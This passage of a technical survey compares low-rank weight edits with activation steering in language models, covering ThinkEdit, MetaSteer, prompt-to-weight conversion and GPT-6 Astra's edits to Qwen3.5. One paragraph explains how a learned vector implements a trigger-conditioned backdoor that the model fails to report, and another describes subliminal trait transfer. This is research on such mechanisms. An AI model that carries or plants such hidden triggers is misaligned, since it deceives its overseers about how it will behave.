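Later layers respond to what the edited layer adds, and their responses can be far larger than the addition itself. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) measures the two effects separately in Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning. For each matrix that writes into the residual stream, it compares the output of the weight change itself with the output that the original weights produce from their altered inputs. The original weights accounted for more than 99 per cent of the shift, both along the direction under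 study and orthogonal to it. Accuracy was 34.3 per cent with only the changes to matrices that do not write into the residual stream, such as the query, key and value matrices, and 25.0 per cent with only the changes to those that do.

A steering vector also changes what later layers compute. If a vector and a weight edit produce the same residual stream at every position after one layer, and the later layers have the same weights, then those layers produce the same output. So it is enough to compare how the vector and the edit change the residual stream at that layer.

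### When the size barely varies

If a rank-one edit's size is the same for every token, the edit is a bias, a constant vector that the layer adds to its output. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) similarly likens a learned steering vector to fine-tuning a single bias. We can measure how close an edit is to a bias from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its size across tokens. The best constant replacement has size μ and leaves an average squared error of σ², so it captures a share μ²/(μ² + σ²) of the edit's average squared contribution.

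Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found an edit for which this share is close to one. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, has a thinking mode in which it reasons at length before answering, but it usually repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it finished thinking on only one or two of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and scored 15.4 per cent. Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients on the model's own correct answers. Training 1,398 of these weights raised the score to 42.9 per cent, while training the same number at random positions gave 16.3 per cent.

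Of the 1,398 weights, 888 were in four columns of the attention output matrices in the first three layers. Each of these columns is the vector that one channel writes into the residual stream (a row of W_O in the notation used here). An edit to one such column has rank one, and it adds a fixed vector multiplied at each token by the channel's activation. The last column of the table below shows the formula above applied to Syed's measurements.

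| Channel | Mean activation | Standard deviation | Share a constant captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, channel 1105 | 2.244 | 0.176 | 99.4% |
| Layer 0, channel 826 | −2.126 | 0.445 | 95.8% |
| Layer 1, channel 1583 | −2.198 | 0.354 | 97.5% |
| Layer 2, channel 1492 | −2.688 | 0.067 | 99.9% |

For the median channel in these layers the share is between about 1 and 5 per cent, so the four are highly unusual. Syed's explanation is that the training data favour the same shift at every token, towards finishing sooner, but Qwen3.5's linear layers have no biases that could produce it. The easiest substitute is to change the weights applied to a channel that is already constant. If the channel's mean is μ_c and the edit changes its column of weights by Δ_c, the edit adds approximately μ_c Δ_c to the layer's output at every position.

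To test this, Syed trained a separate edit confined to the four columns, which contain 4,096 weights. It scored 45.8 and 44.0 per cent in two runs on the full benchmark, while an edit to four random columns of the same matrices scored about 20 per cent. He then restored the original weights and added one fixed vector, calculated from the formula, in each of the three layers.

| Model, on the first 96 problems | Accuracy | Answers that finished thinking |
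|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 11.5% | 1 |
| Four-column edit | 42.7% | 69 |
| Unedited, plus three fixed vectors | 45.8% | 57 |

The model with vectors and the edited model differ by three problems out of 96, which is too few to favour either. On fixed text, they agreed on the most likely next token 98.1 per cent of the time, compared with 93.2 per cent for the unedited and edited models. But the vectors ended fewer of the loops, so the small variation they leave out, or the averaging, may still matter a little.

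The test covers only the four-column edit, not the whole 1,398-weight edit. The part of the larger edit that lies in the four columns scored about 25 per cent on its own, and the remaining 510 weights scored about 33 per cent. Syed did not test whether those 510 weights also act as a constant.

Each of the three vectors has to be added at its own layer. When Syed put all three into one column in layer 0, the score fell to 20.8 per cent, although their sum was the same. Adding a constant can also have very different effects in different contexts. On looping text, the parent edit of the four-column discovery lowered the mean log-probability of the end-of-thinking marker from −26.9 to −29.7, but raised its highest log-probability in each text from −8.0 to −5.8.

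In models that do have biases, changing them is a more direct way to steer, but only some biases behave like steering vectors. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares training the existing biases of several models with adding one new vector at the output of each block (an attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it). The Qwen2.5 models have biases only on queries, keys and values. Changing a value bias adds a constant to the head's output, while changing a query bias alters where the head attends. That constant still passes through the block's feed-forward layer, whereas a vector added at the block's output does not.

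### A first-order equivalence

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask a broader question: when can a change in activations imitate fine-tuning? They allow the change to depend on the activations, so their "steering" includes more than fixed vectors. They analyse the feed-forward layer, which in most current models computes

GLU(h) = W_d m, with m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h).

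Here h is the input column vector, φ is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrices W_g and W_u produce the hidden activations m, and W_d maps m into the residual stream.

A small shift Δh in the input changes the output through two terms, one containing W_g Δh and the other W_u Δh. Small weight changes produce two terms of the same form, with (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_u)h in those places, plus a third term, (ΔW_d)m, which is the direct effect of changing the matrix that writes the layer's output. Steering at the layer's input has no counterpart to this third term. The attention output matrix W_O has the same role as W_d, so editing it adds a similar term, r_i ΔW_O, that a vector added before the attention layer does not directly supply.

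Adding the shift after the feed-forward layer solves this part of the problem, since the shift can then make any change to the layer's output directly. Adila and colleagues intervene later, at the end of the block, where the feed-forward output has been added to the rest of the residual stream. In a Llama 3.2 model, the feed-forward output made up only 40 to 70 per cent of the magnitude of the block's output, and an intervention on it alone would miss changes that attention had made.

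The shift that reproduces a weight change generally depends on h, because (ΔW_g)h does. The result therefore links weight edits to input-dependent steering. It holds only for small changes, and Adila and colleagues say it may fail when perturbations are large.

They also prove that each method can represent functions that the other cannot. In their example, an input x and a feature F(x) both lie along the first axis of a plane, and the model outputs (x + F(x), 0). Three kinds of change are possible:

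- Fine-tuning the matrix that writes F gives (x + α₁F(x), α₂F(x)). The coefficient of x stays at 1.
- Linear steering of the output gives (β₁(x + F(x)), β₂(x + F(x))). The terms x and F(x) always change together.
- Both together can give (γ₁x + γ₂F(x), 0), with almost any pair of coefficients.

Let F(x) be x for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. Along the first axis, the unedited model computes x + F(x), so it sends 1 to 2 and −1 to −1. Suppose we want it to send 1 to 0 and −1 to −2 instead. Fine-tuning F alone cannot do this, because F(−1) is zero and the output stays at −1. Linear steering alone also fails, because it would have to multiply the first output by 0 and the second by 2. Adding a fixed vector fails too, because it would have to subtract 2 from the first output and 1 from the second. The two methods work together if fine-tuning flips the sign of F and linear steering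 then doubles the result. The output is then 2(x − F(x)), which is 0 at x = 1 and −2 at x = −1.

Their experiments used a steering adapter of the form h + W₂φ(W₁h) at every block, usually with a linear φ. Averaged over six tests of reading, reasoning and arithmetic, the rank-8 adapter came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning while training about 0.04 per cent of the parameters. It beat LoRA on the two models with about a billion parameters, but on Qwen3 4B LoRA scored 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and the adapter scored below full fine-tuning.

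The more informative comparison is between a rank-one adapter, whose output varies in size with the input, and a single fixed vector per block. The figures are average differences from full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Model | LoRA, rank 8 | Rank-one steering adapter | One fixed vector per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −1.5 | −4.7 |
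| Qwen3 4B | +0.8 | −2.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.1 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Letting the added vector's size depend on the input helped on three of the four models, by 0.8 to 3.2 points, although the rank-one adapter that did this also had about twice as many parameters or more. Fixed vectors did surprisingly well given that they don't change with the input. Their largest shortfall was on ListOps, a test of long nested calculations, where Qwen3 4B scored 65.3 per cent with vectors and 77.1 per cent with full fine-tuning. The rank-one adapter did even worse there, so varying the size was not enough to close the gap.

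Early in joint training, LoRA and the steering adapter tended to learn the same directions, so combining them did not automatically make use of their different abilities. Forcing their outputs into orthogonal subspaces raised Gemma's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems to 24.4 per cent, compared with 22.8 without the constraint, 22.6 for LoRA alone and 21.6 for steering alone. The benefit was uneven, however, and on one language test Llama 3.2 1B scored 59.3 per cent with the constrained combination but 64.3 with a larger LoRA adapter.

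### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

The same question came up publicly in November 2026, about an edit that another language model had written. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics without using gradients. Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the edited model's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, and its score on an instruction-following test tripled. Takehi and colleagues described this as "natively" editing weights and predicted that language models would soon optimise neural networks by reasoning about their weights.

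The edit is in two feed-forward layers, not in attention, but it changes the matrices that write into the residual stream, so the algebra of an output edit applies. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs it from the published logs:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had a productive piece of reasoning and a version that got stuck in a loop.
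2. It ran them through the model, averaged the residual stream over each kind of text, and took the difference. Scaled to length one, this is the loop direction u.
3. It measured how far each column w_j of the writing matrix points along u.
4. In layers 15 and 19, it chose the 64 columns that wrote the most along u on looping text and replaced each w_j with w_j − 6(u · w_j)u.

Subtracting the component along u once would remove it, but subtracting it six times reverses it and makes it five times as large, so a column that pushed towards looping now pushes away from it. Barry reports that in Astra's own tests on batches of training problems, the unedited model scored about 9 per cent. Removing the component from every column in both layers raised the score to 33 per cent, and subtracting it three times raised it to 48 per cent. The final edit scored 55 per cent, while a control with a random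 direction scored 12.5 per cent, so the choice of direction mattered.

Every edited column in a layer changes by a multiple of the same vector u, so the edit to that layer has rank one. If h_t holds the layer's hidden activations at token t, the edit adds (v · h_t)u to the residual stream, where v lists the multiples. Zhi Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that this makes the edit a special case of context-dependent activation steering, in which a fixed direction is added with a strength that is linear in the current activations. The algebra is right, and it holds for any rank-one edit to a writing matrix, however the edit was found. In this case, editing the weights and steering the activations are two ways to implement the same function.

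Astra's edit differs from adding a steering vector because the amount it writes along u varies with the text. Syed measured this amount for the 64 edited units and found that its mean was 0.93 times its standard deviation in layer 15 and 0.76 times in layer 19. By the formula above, the best constant would capture about 46 and 37 per cent of the edit's squared contribution, compared with 96 to 99.9 per cent for Syed's four channels. The amount was also 40 to 56 per cent larger on looping text than on text that finished.

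Both follow-ups improved on Astra's choice of v. Zhi Wang and colleagues made the edit more effective by training v, which they called a "sensing vector". Barry used a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, to find a sparse v that pushes looping tokens at least a certain distance away from u and barely moves productive tokens. The resulting edit changed 16,291 weights, about an eighth as many as Astra's, and scored 51.7 per cent on MATH-500, against 50.9 for Astra's edit in the same test. With a direction computed from the model's own output by a simple repetition detector, it scored 47.8. Zhi Wang and colleagues also found that Astra's short artificial texts provided a better direction than real output.

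Other replies discussed what the result shows about Astra's abilities. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that the experiments in which Astra read raw weights used networks of at most 172,000 weights. For Qwen, Astra wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks a capable human researcher could have done the same, and notes that Qwen's specific fault was looping, not a lack of mathematical ability. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) adds that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. Barry's timings give this some support, since Astra needed 15 minutes to find u and about eight hours of trial and error to settle v.

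These objections don't change the size of the improvement, but they narrow down its possible causes. Astra could not meaningfully improve the performance at mathematics of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Syed's edits raised Qwen's score in thinking mode to roughly the 41 per cent that the unedited model scores with thinking off.

Syed tested his own edits and Astra's on the same model, so his results show how a nearly constant push differs in practice from one that depends on context. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the model scored 52.1 per cent with Astra's edit and 45.7 per cent with Syed's 1,398-weight edit. Astra's edit let the model think at length. It finished 67.8 per cent of its answers, and 76.8 per cent of those were right. With Syed's edit, it finished 87.6 per cent, but only 52.2 per cent of those were right. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model scored 6.7 per cent with Astra's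 edit and 39.5 per cent with Syed's.

The vectors Syed's edit writes are nearly orthogonal to u, which suggests that the two edits do different things. Adding a larger edit of Syed's to Astra's at half strength raised the score to 62.2 per cent, but adding it at full strength made the model stop too early and score 49.7 per cent. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning, while his own, at half strength, makes the model stop when it is done.

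### How often trained adapters reduce to one vector

An ordinary LoRA adapter has no direction chosen in advance, and training can use its full rank, though in some tasks it doesn't. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied cases in which fine-tuning generalises further than expected. For example, a model that learns to pick the risky option in many scenarios also starts to describe itself as risk-taking. They trained rank-64 adapters on the writing matrix of a single feed-forward layer in Gemma 3 12B.

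They then recorded what each adapter added at the last 20 tokens of a training prompt and of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so an adapter with 64 available directions was using essentially one. This measurement ignores length and sign, so although the direction was fixed, the strength could still vary with context, as in Astra's edit.

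A stricter test is to extract the direction, give it a constant size and add it to the original model. On a task that requires the model to identify a hidden numerical function, these vectors matched the adapter in early layers but were less consistent and generalised worse. Wang and colleagues also trained vectors directly, and these did at least as well as the adapters on every task except one with a backdoor. Different training runs for the same function produced quite different vectors, so the adapter did not have to learn one particular direction.

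For the tasks with hidden functions and disguised cities, Wang and colleagues chose by hand where to add the trained vector, applying it only at the tokens of a codename, such as "City 12345". These results therefore do not show that adding a constant vector at every position would work. A persistent edit acts on every token, so it would have to detect the codename through its dependence on x.

In the backdoor task, the model should prefer risky options only when a trigger is present. It did this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind with a learned vector added at the last token of every prompt, even though the vector was the same with or without the trigger. The model failed the harder test of reporting that it has a backdoor, both with the vector and with the adapter. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes the last token's queries in later layers so that they match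 the trigger's keys when the trigger is present. When they restored the original queries in all these layers, the backdoor stopped working. They call the evidence preliminary, but it fits the logit formula, because adding a constant to a query affects the logit for each key differently.

Low-rank training may favour solutions that act like a steering vector. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studies how a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the text has no apparent connection with the trait. It attributes much of this effect to the transfer of a steering vector, in which a model trained on a steered model's output learns the same vector. The transfer was weaker in full fine-tuning than in low-rank training, and much weaker in a Gemma model than in a Qwen model. Findings from LoRA adapters may therefore not hold for fine-tuning in general.

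In image models, steering vectors sometimes can't reproduce what an adapter does. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) started with adapters that taught the image generator FLUX.1-dev to draw particular fictional people. It then fitted steering vectors and a LoRA adapter of the same size to each original adapter. With the vectors, the images matched the person's general appearance but showed somebody else, while the new LoRA adapter kept the identity. Both had the same number of parameters, so the difference came from what each could express. These studies each cover only a handful of tasks, mostly with feed-forward adapters, so they don't establish how often a steering vector can replace an attention adapter.

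### Where the equivalence holds

An edit λ(xA)B to a matrix that writes into the residual stream is identical to adding a steering vector at the same layer and at every position, including those in the prompt, if (xA)B has the same value at every position of every input. For a value edit in one head, x_j A only needs to be the same for every token the head can read, because the attention weights then average equal numbers. Real edits meet these conditions only approximately, and for a rank-one edit the share μ²/(μ² + σ²) measures how closely. Behaviour can still differ when the share is high, since later layers may be sensitive to the small remainder, and it can be the same even when the share is low.

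When the size varies, a rank-one edit to a writing matrix still equals steering along a fixed direction, with a strength linear in the matrix's input. This holds exactly at any strength, without Adila and colleagues' first-order approximation. At rank r, the edit equals adding up to r fixed vectors, each with its own varying strength. A value edit that covers several heads can need one vector per head even at rank one.

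Query-key edits are not equivalent to adding a steering vector, except on inputs where the values that gain attention and the values that lose it happen to differ along the same line. These edits change how the head mixes the current context, so no fixed vector added at the edited layer's output can match their effect across contexts. A vector added earlier in the model can still cause such a change by altering the queries.

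Any fixed steering vector can be made a permanent part of a model by adding it to a layer's output bias. If the architecture has no biases, a low-rank edit can approximate the vector, but its accuracy depends on how closely the layer's inputs share a nonzero component that stays constant.

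## How is such an edit trained or calculated?

The formulas so far assume that the thin matrices A and B are already known. Researchers mainly find such edits by training them on examples of better and worse replies, calculating them from activations, converting a prompt into weights, or having a frontier language model search for a change that works. Not all of these edits are in attention layers, and one of the most thoroughly tested still needs its target written in the prompt.

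### Training on preferences

Jafari and colleagues' MetaSteer trains rank-16 LoRA adapters on the query, key, value and output matrices of every layer, 128 matrices in Llama 3.1 8B. The training data come from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards a concept. Each concept, such as "Boolean indicators of truth values", is a short description of a feature that a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into more interpretable parts) found in a Gemma or Llama model.

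Each training example has an instruction x, a concept c, and two replies to x, one that expresses c (y⁺) and one that does not (y⁻). For example, if x is "How to lose weight?" and c is installation instructions for software, y⁺ might be advice to download a meal-plan module and adjust the calorie settings.

Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other one. Let ρ(y) be the log-probability of reply y under the edited model minus its log-probability under the frozen original. The loss for one example is

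−log σ(β[ρ(y⁺) − ρ(y⁻)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and β is 0.1. At the start the edit is zero, so both values of ρ are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.626.

The dataset for the Llama and Qwen models has 164,845 training pairs covering 15,771 concepts, but only 142 instructions. Each instruction has one concept-free reply, which is y⁻ for every concept paired with that instruction, so information about a particular concept comes only from y⁺. The preferred replies are also shorter, averaging 352 characters against 652, so the loss may favor brevity as well as the concept.

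The model receives the target concept as text in the prompt. Each user message has a part headed "Instruction" and a part headed "Steering Direction", which describes the concept. Jafari and colleagues use this format in training and in all their steering tests. To make a model answer in another language, for example, they write "Respond in" and the name of the language under the second heading. The edit is persistent, but it stores a general tendency to follow the steering description, so someone still has to write that description. This general tendency also explains why a single adapter can handle concepts that were not in its training data.

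The table compares MetaSteer with a reference method on each benchmark. AxBench scores how well replies express the concept, how well they follow the instruction and how fluent they are. CLaS-Bench tests whether a model answers relevantly in a requested language, and PersonalityBench tests how it expresses personality traits. The last column gives the points for acting out emotions in the bargaining games.

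| Model | AxBench | CLaS-Bench | PersonalityBench | Games (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 → 1.62 | 67.8 → 75.4 | 4.94 → 4.93 | 11 → 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.32 → 1.55 | 84.5 → 87.2 | 4.95 → 4.93 | 14 → 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.05 → 1.51 | 81.1 → 85.8 | 4.92 → 4.95 | 16 → 22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.24 → 1.52 | 94.0 → 94.7 | 4.93 → 4.98 | 16 → 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.35 → 1.57 | 62.6 → 72.5 | 4.95 → 4.92 | 18 → 16 |
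| Qwen3 4B | 1.53 → 1.59 | 80.4 → 81.6 | 4.94 → 4.95 | 16 → 17 |

MetaSteer scored higher on AxBench and CLaS-Bench for every model. PersonalityBench hardly separates the methods because both score close to the maximum of 5. The AxBench gains come mostly from stronger expression of the concept, while the instruction-following score fell in five of the six models (from 1.77 to 1.47 in Gemma 2 2B). AxBench also draws its test concepts from the same kind of source as the training data, so CLaS-Bench is the better test of transfer.

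The reference method on AxBench is a prompt, so the edit adds something to what a prompt can achieve. But the comparisons don't include the unedited model with the same two-part message, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the edited weights.

A prompt-free version would train on one concept without mentioning it in the message. There is some reason to expect the result to resemble a steering vector. The difference in log-probability between two possible next tokens equals h · (e⁺ − e⁻), where h is the model's final activation and e⁺ and e⁻ are the tokens' output vectors. For a given pair of tokens, the gradient of the loss with respect to h therefore lies along the same line in every context. But different examples involve different tokens, so a single direction for a whole behaviour is only an approximation.

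Jafari and colleagues measured how well such a direction describes MetaSteer's effects. For 150 concepts, they compared the average shift that MetaSteer caused in the last layer with a steering vector from contrasting examples. The two agreed best for broad changes, such as the language or format of a reply, and less well for concepts such as the framing of an argument.

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) trains an edit without a target in the prompt or labelled replies. The data are 800 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, "honest" or "dishonest", and stop before the model's reply. The edit rotates and rescales the r largest singular components of the matrices that write to the residual stream, in attention and feed-forward layers, so its rank is at most r. A number α sets the direction of steering. The loss pushes the difference between the paired activations one way when α is 1 and the opposite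 way when α is −1, while constraints keep the next-token probabilities close to those of the original model. Training does not determine which sign means "honest", so Clark identifies it afterwards with a small validation set.

On 1,360 moral dilemmas, the edited Gemma 3 1B scored 6.9 times as high as the same model with a simple prompt such as "You are honest". Clark did not compare the edited model with carefully engineered prompts. Results varied between random seeds, especially in larger models.

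### Calculating an edit from activations

If a steering vector already captures a behaviour, somebody can calculate an edit from it without any training. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, do this for reasoning models that sometimes think too briefly. They studied three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and found that accuracy dropped when the reasoning was very short, even on easy problems. Their procedure has four steps:

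1. Collect the model's reasoning on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Keep the cases with more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning and those with fewer than 100.
2. In each layer, average the residual stream after attention over the reasoning tokens of each group. Subtract the short average from the long one and scale the result to length one. This row v is the length direction.
3. For each head, average what it adds to the residual stream during short reasoning, and measure how far this average points along −v. Select the top 2 per cent of heads.
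4. Replace the output matrix W_O of each selected head with W_O − (W_O vᵀ)v.

The correction in the last step is a rank-one edit λAB with A = W_O vᵀ, B = v and λ = −1. It removes the part of the head's output that lies along v and leaves the part orthogonal to v unchanged. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the unedited head adds (3, 1) to the residual stream, the component along v is 0.6·3 + 0.8·1 = 2.6. The edit subtracts 2.6v, so the head adds (1.44, −1.08) instead.

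The sign of v cancels because v appears twice in the correction. Sun and colleagues select heads that push towards short reasoning, but the edit also stops those heads from pushing towards long reasoning.

Before editing anything, they checked the direction by steering with it. Adding a multiple of v to the residual stream made the reasoning longer in all three models, and subtracting it made the reasoning shorter and less accurate. On the school mathematics test, longer reasoning raised the 8B model's accuracy by about 10 per cent but lowered the 1.5B model's by a similar amount. The heads that pushed most strongly towards short reasoning were mainly in the middle layers.

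The edit changed about 0.1 per cent of each model's parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the edit, averaged over ten runs.

| Test | 1.5B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 79.2 → 83.3 | 82.3 → 89.0 | 90.8 → 93.5 |
| MMLU elementary mathematics | 68.5 → 86.2 | 96.0 → 96.1 | 95.1 → 96.5 |
| MATH, easiest level | 93.0 → 93.9 | 93.5 → 94.1 | 96.3 → 96.5 |
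| MATH, hardest level | 75.5 → 74.9 | 85.5 → 85.9 | 90.3 → 91.2 |
| MATH-500 | 82.2 → 82.7 | 87.3 → 87.6 | 91.5 → 91.8 |

The average gain is 2.4 points, but it falls to 1.3 without the 1.5B model's large gain on MMLU. Sun and colleagues read that model's MMLU answers and found that the unedited version sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format, while the edited version followed it more reliably. The next largest gains are on GSM8K, whose training problems also supplied the length direction.

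The edit had a larger effect on short reasoning, which was its target. Among the 5 per cent of the 8B model's MATH-500 answers with the shortest reasoning, accuracy rose from 82.0 to 92.8 per cent, and the average length of the reasoning rose from 160 to 305 tokens. The shortest answers were picked separately before and after the edit, so they may come from different problems. Over all answers, the average length changed by less than 7 per cent in each model.

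Multiplying the correction by a number c leaves (1 − c) times the original component along v. ThinkEdit uses c = 1, which removes the component, while GPT-6 Astra's edit to the feed-forward layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B used c = 6. Other methods also start from a contrast. Steer2Edit turns a steering vector into edits of individual model components, and contrastive weight steering takes the difference between the weights of models fine-tuned towards opposite behaviours.

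### Converting a prompt into weights

An instruction in a prompt changes the activations in the right way, so a designer can record those changes and look for weights that reproduce them. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) does this in the feed-forward layers, not in attention. When the instruction is in the prompt, attention passes information from it to the next feed-forward layer. When the instruction is removed, the edit makes that layer behave as if it still received this information.

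The conversion is exact for a single token. Let a be the attention step's output (including the residual stream) without the instruction, and let a + δ be its output with the instruction.

With vectors as columns, the first feed-forward matrix W becomes

W' = W + W δ aᵀ / ‖a‖²,

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. The added part has rank one. The new matrix maps a to Wa + Wδ, which is what W would have produced from a + δ. A second correction adds δ to the layer's output bias, because a copy of the attention output bypasses the feed-forward layer.

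Dherin and colleagues had proved this result earlier in 2025. Each token needs its own δ and its own patch, however, so the patches cannot simply replace the prompt. Mazzawi and colleagues look for a fixed vector and a fixed matrix that come as close as possible to all the patches:

1. Run the original model on a few examples with the instruction, and record the attention outputs in every layer.
2. Run the patched model on the same examples without the instruction, and find the remaining difference δ at each token.
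3. Average the differences to get the fixed vector. Use least squares to find the matrix M that brings Ma closest to Wδ over all the tokens.
4. Add the vector and the matrix to the layer, then repeat for the next layer, whose inputs have now changed.

The vector is the same average difference that activation steering uses. Each kind of averaging loses something. For example, suppose the instruction shifts the attention output along one direction, by different amounts at three tokens.

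| Attention output a | Shift needed | Shift from the average vector | Shift from the fitted matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| (0, 1) | −2 | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The vector shifts every token by the same amount, which has the wrong sign for the second token. The matrix gets all the signs right because its effect depends on a, but it cannot match all three amounts. It could match any two of them exactly, because those tokens' attention outputs are linearly independent. When there are few examples and thousands of dimensions, the matrix can therefore fit the examples perfectly and still give the wrong shift on new text.

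The experiments with Gemma 3 1B show both the promise and this weakness. Five or ten examples were enough for most tasks. Without the instruction, the patched model added or multiplied three digits perfectly on a small test set, matching the prompted original, although this was its best result over ten steps of patching. It translated French words with 92.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.4 for the prompted original. When rewriting toxic sentences, it reduced toxicity as much as the prompted model did, but its rewrites were less similar to the reference versions (scoring 62.2 against 68.1). The biggest loss was in naming countries' capitals, where accuracy was 47.6 per cent with the patch and 79.0 with the prompt.

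Mazzawi and colleagues also patched in small dictionaries of invented keys and values. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the test questions had the same wording as those used to calculate the patch.

| Entries in the dictionary | Same wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

The unpatched model answered perfectly when the dictionary was in its prompt. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting and suggest stronger regularisation. The matrix is a combination of rank-one pieces, one per token, so its rank can grow with the amount of text. For dictionaries with 16 or more entries, they kept only its 40 largest components.

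A second network, the generator, can instead convert a task description or some example prompts into the entries of A and B for another model. Its designers can train it to reproduce existing adapters, or they can attach each generated adapter to the target model and train the generator on that model's errors. This training takes a lot of compute, but each new adapter then requires only one run of the generator. *Drag-and-Drop LLMs* (2025) generates LoRA adapters from prompts this way. HyperSteer, which Jafari and colleagues discuss, generates steering vectors from text.

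Once the generator has produced an adapter, the task description can be removed from the prompt, whereas MetaSteer's steering line has to stay. However, the generator must translate the description into weights correctly, while in MetaSteer the edited model interprets the text itself.

### Search by a frontier model

The methods above require somebody to specify the target through replies, contrasting examples or an instruction. In *Keel*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) describe only a symptom and let GPT-6 Astra look for the cause. The symptom is that the 0.8B and 2B versions of Qwen3.5, when answering questions about images, often repeat themselves until they run out of tokens. On practice questions, the smaller model failed to finish 47 per cent of its answers, and 85 per cent of those ended in repeated text.

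A control program first runs the unedited model on 512 practice questions and records how it fails. Astra receives this record and a copy of the weights. It can write Python code to analyse and change the weights and can request up to 40 runs of the model, but the program blocks gradients and training. Several independent sessions each submit one final edit or none. The program then tests the edits on 1,000 new questions and keeps the most accurate one that raises accuracy and reduces unfinished answers by more than two standard errors. If the two best edits change different matrices, it also tests them together.

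The goal given to Astra mattered because a successful repair greatly reduces the number of loops, while a change of a few points in accuracy is hard to distinguish from noise in a few hundred answers. In the session that produced the selected 0.8B edit, 18 of 31 comparisons showed a drop in loops of more than two standard errors, but only one showed an accuracy gain of more than two standard errors. Four of the five sessions with higher accuracy as the only goal ended without an edit.

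In one session on the 2B model, Astra multiplied the output matrix of a single head in layer 19 by 1.5. Astra reported that this raised accuracy on a diagnostic set by 7.81 points, and that multiplying by 0.5 lowered it by the same amount. Strengthening the neighbouring head equally also lowered accuracy, so the effect seems specific to the head. The diagnostic evidence is weak because these comparisons covered at most 256 questions, so a change of 7.81 points is at most 20 questions. On the 1,000 new questions, the edit raised accuracy by 2.9 points, with a standard error of 1.4, and reduced unfinished answers by 4.4 points.

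One number specifies this edit, but the edit is not low-rank. Multiplying W_O by 1.5 changes about half a million weights and adds 0.5W_O, which has the same rank as W_O. That rank can be as high as 256 in this head. The head attends to the same tokens and writes in the same directions as before, but its output is 1.5 times as large.

Fan and colleagues combined the scaled head with a low-rank edit from another session, so their benchmark results do not show the effect of the scaled head alone. In each of four heads, the low-rank edit reverses the output's component along a direction associated with repetition. On a diagnostic set, removing these components reduced the share of answers lost to repetition from 25.0 to 13.3 per cent, and reversing them reduced it to 7.1 per cent. The combined edit raised average accuracy on six image benchmarks by 5.2 points.

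On the 0.8B model, the selected edit is close to ThinkEdit's. Astra compared the residual stream during repetitive and normal reasoning to find one direction per layer, then halved the component along it in the attention output matrices of 15 layers (c = 0.5 in the formula above). Twelve of those layers use linear attention. The share of benchmark answers that looped fell from 26.1 to 4.3 per cent, and average accuracy rose from 48.2 to 51.9 per cent. Amplifying the component made repetition worse, and an edit of the same size along an orthogonal direction did not have the same benefit.

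A fixed recipe did at least as well on this model. Directional ablation takes the difference between average activations on failed and correct answers and removes some or all of it from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. It reached 52.9 per cent. (Keel's best result on this model, 56.1 per cent, came from adding a further feed-forward edit to Astra's earlier one.)

On the 2B model, directional ablation produced no edit that passed its test. Keel's search did, but the two tests were not equally strict. Directional ablation's edits had to raise accuracy by more than two standard errors on 256 questions, while Keel's needed only some gain in accuracy on 1,000 questions, along with a clear drop in unfinished answers.

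### Training the queries for one context

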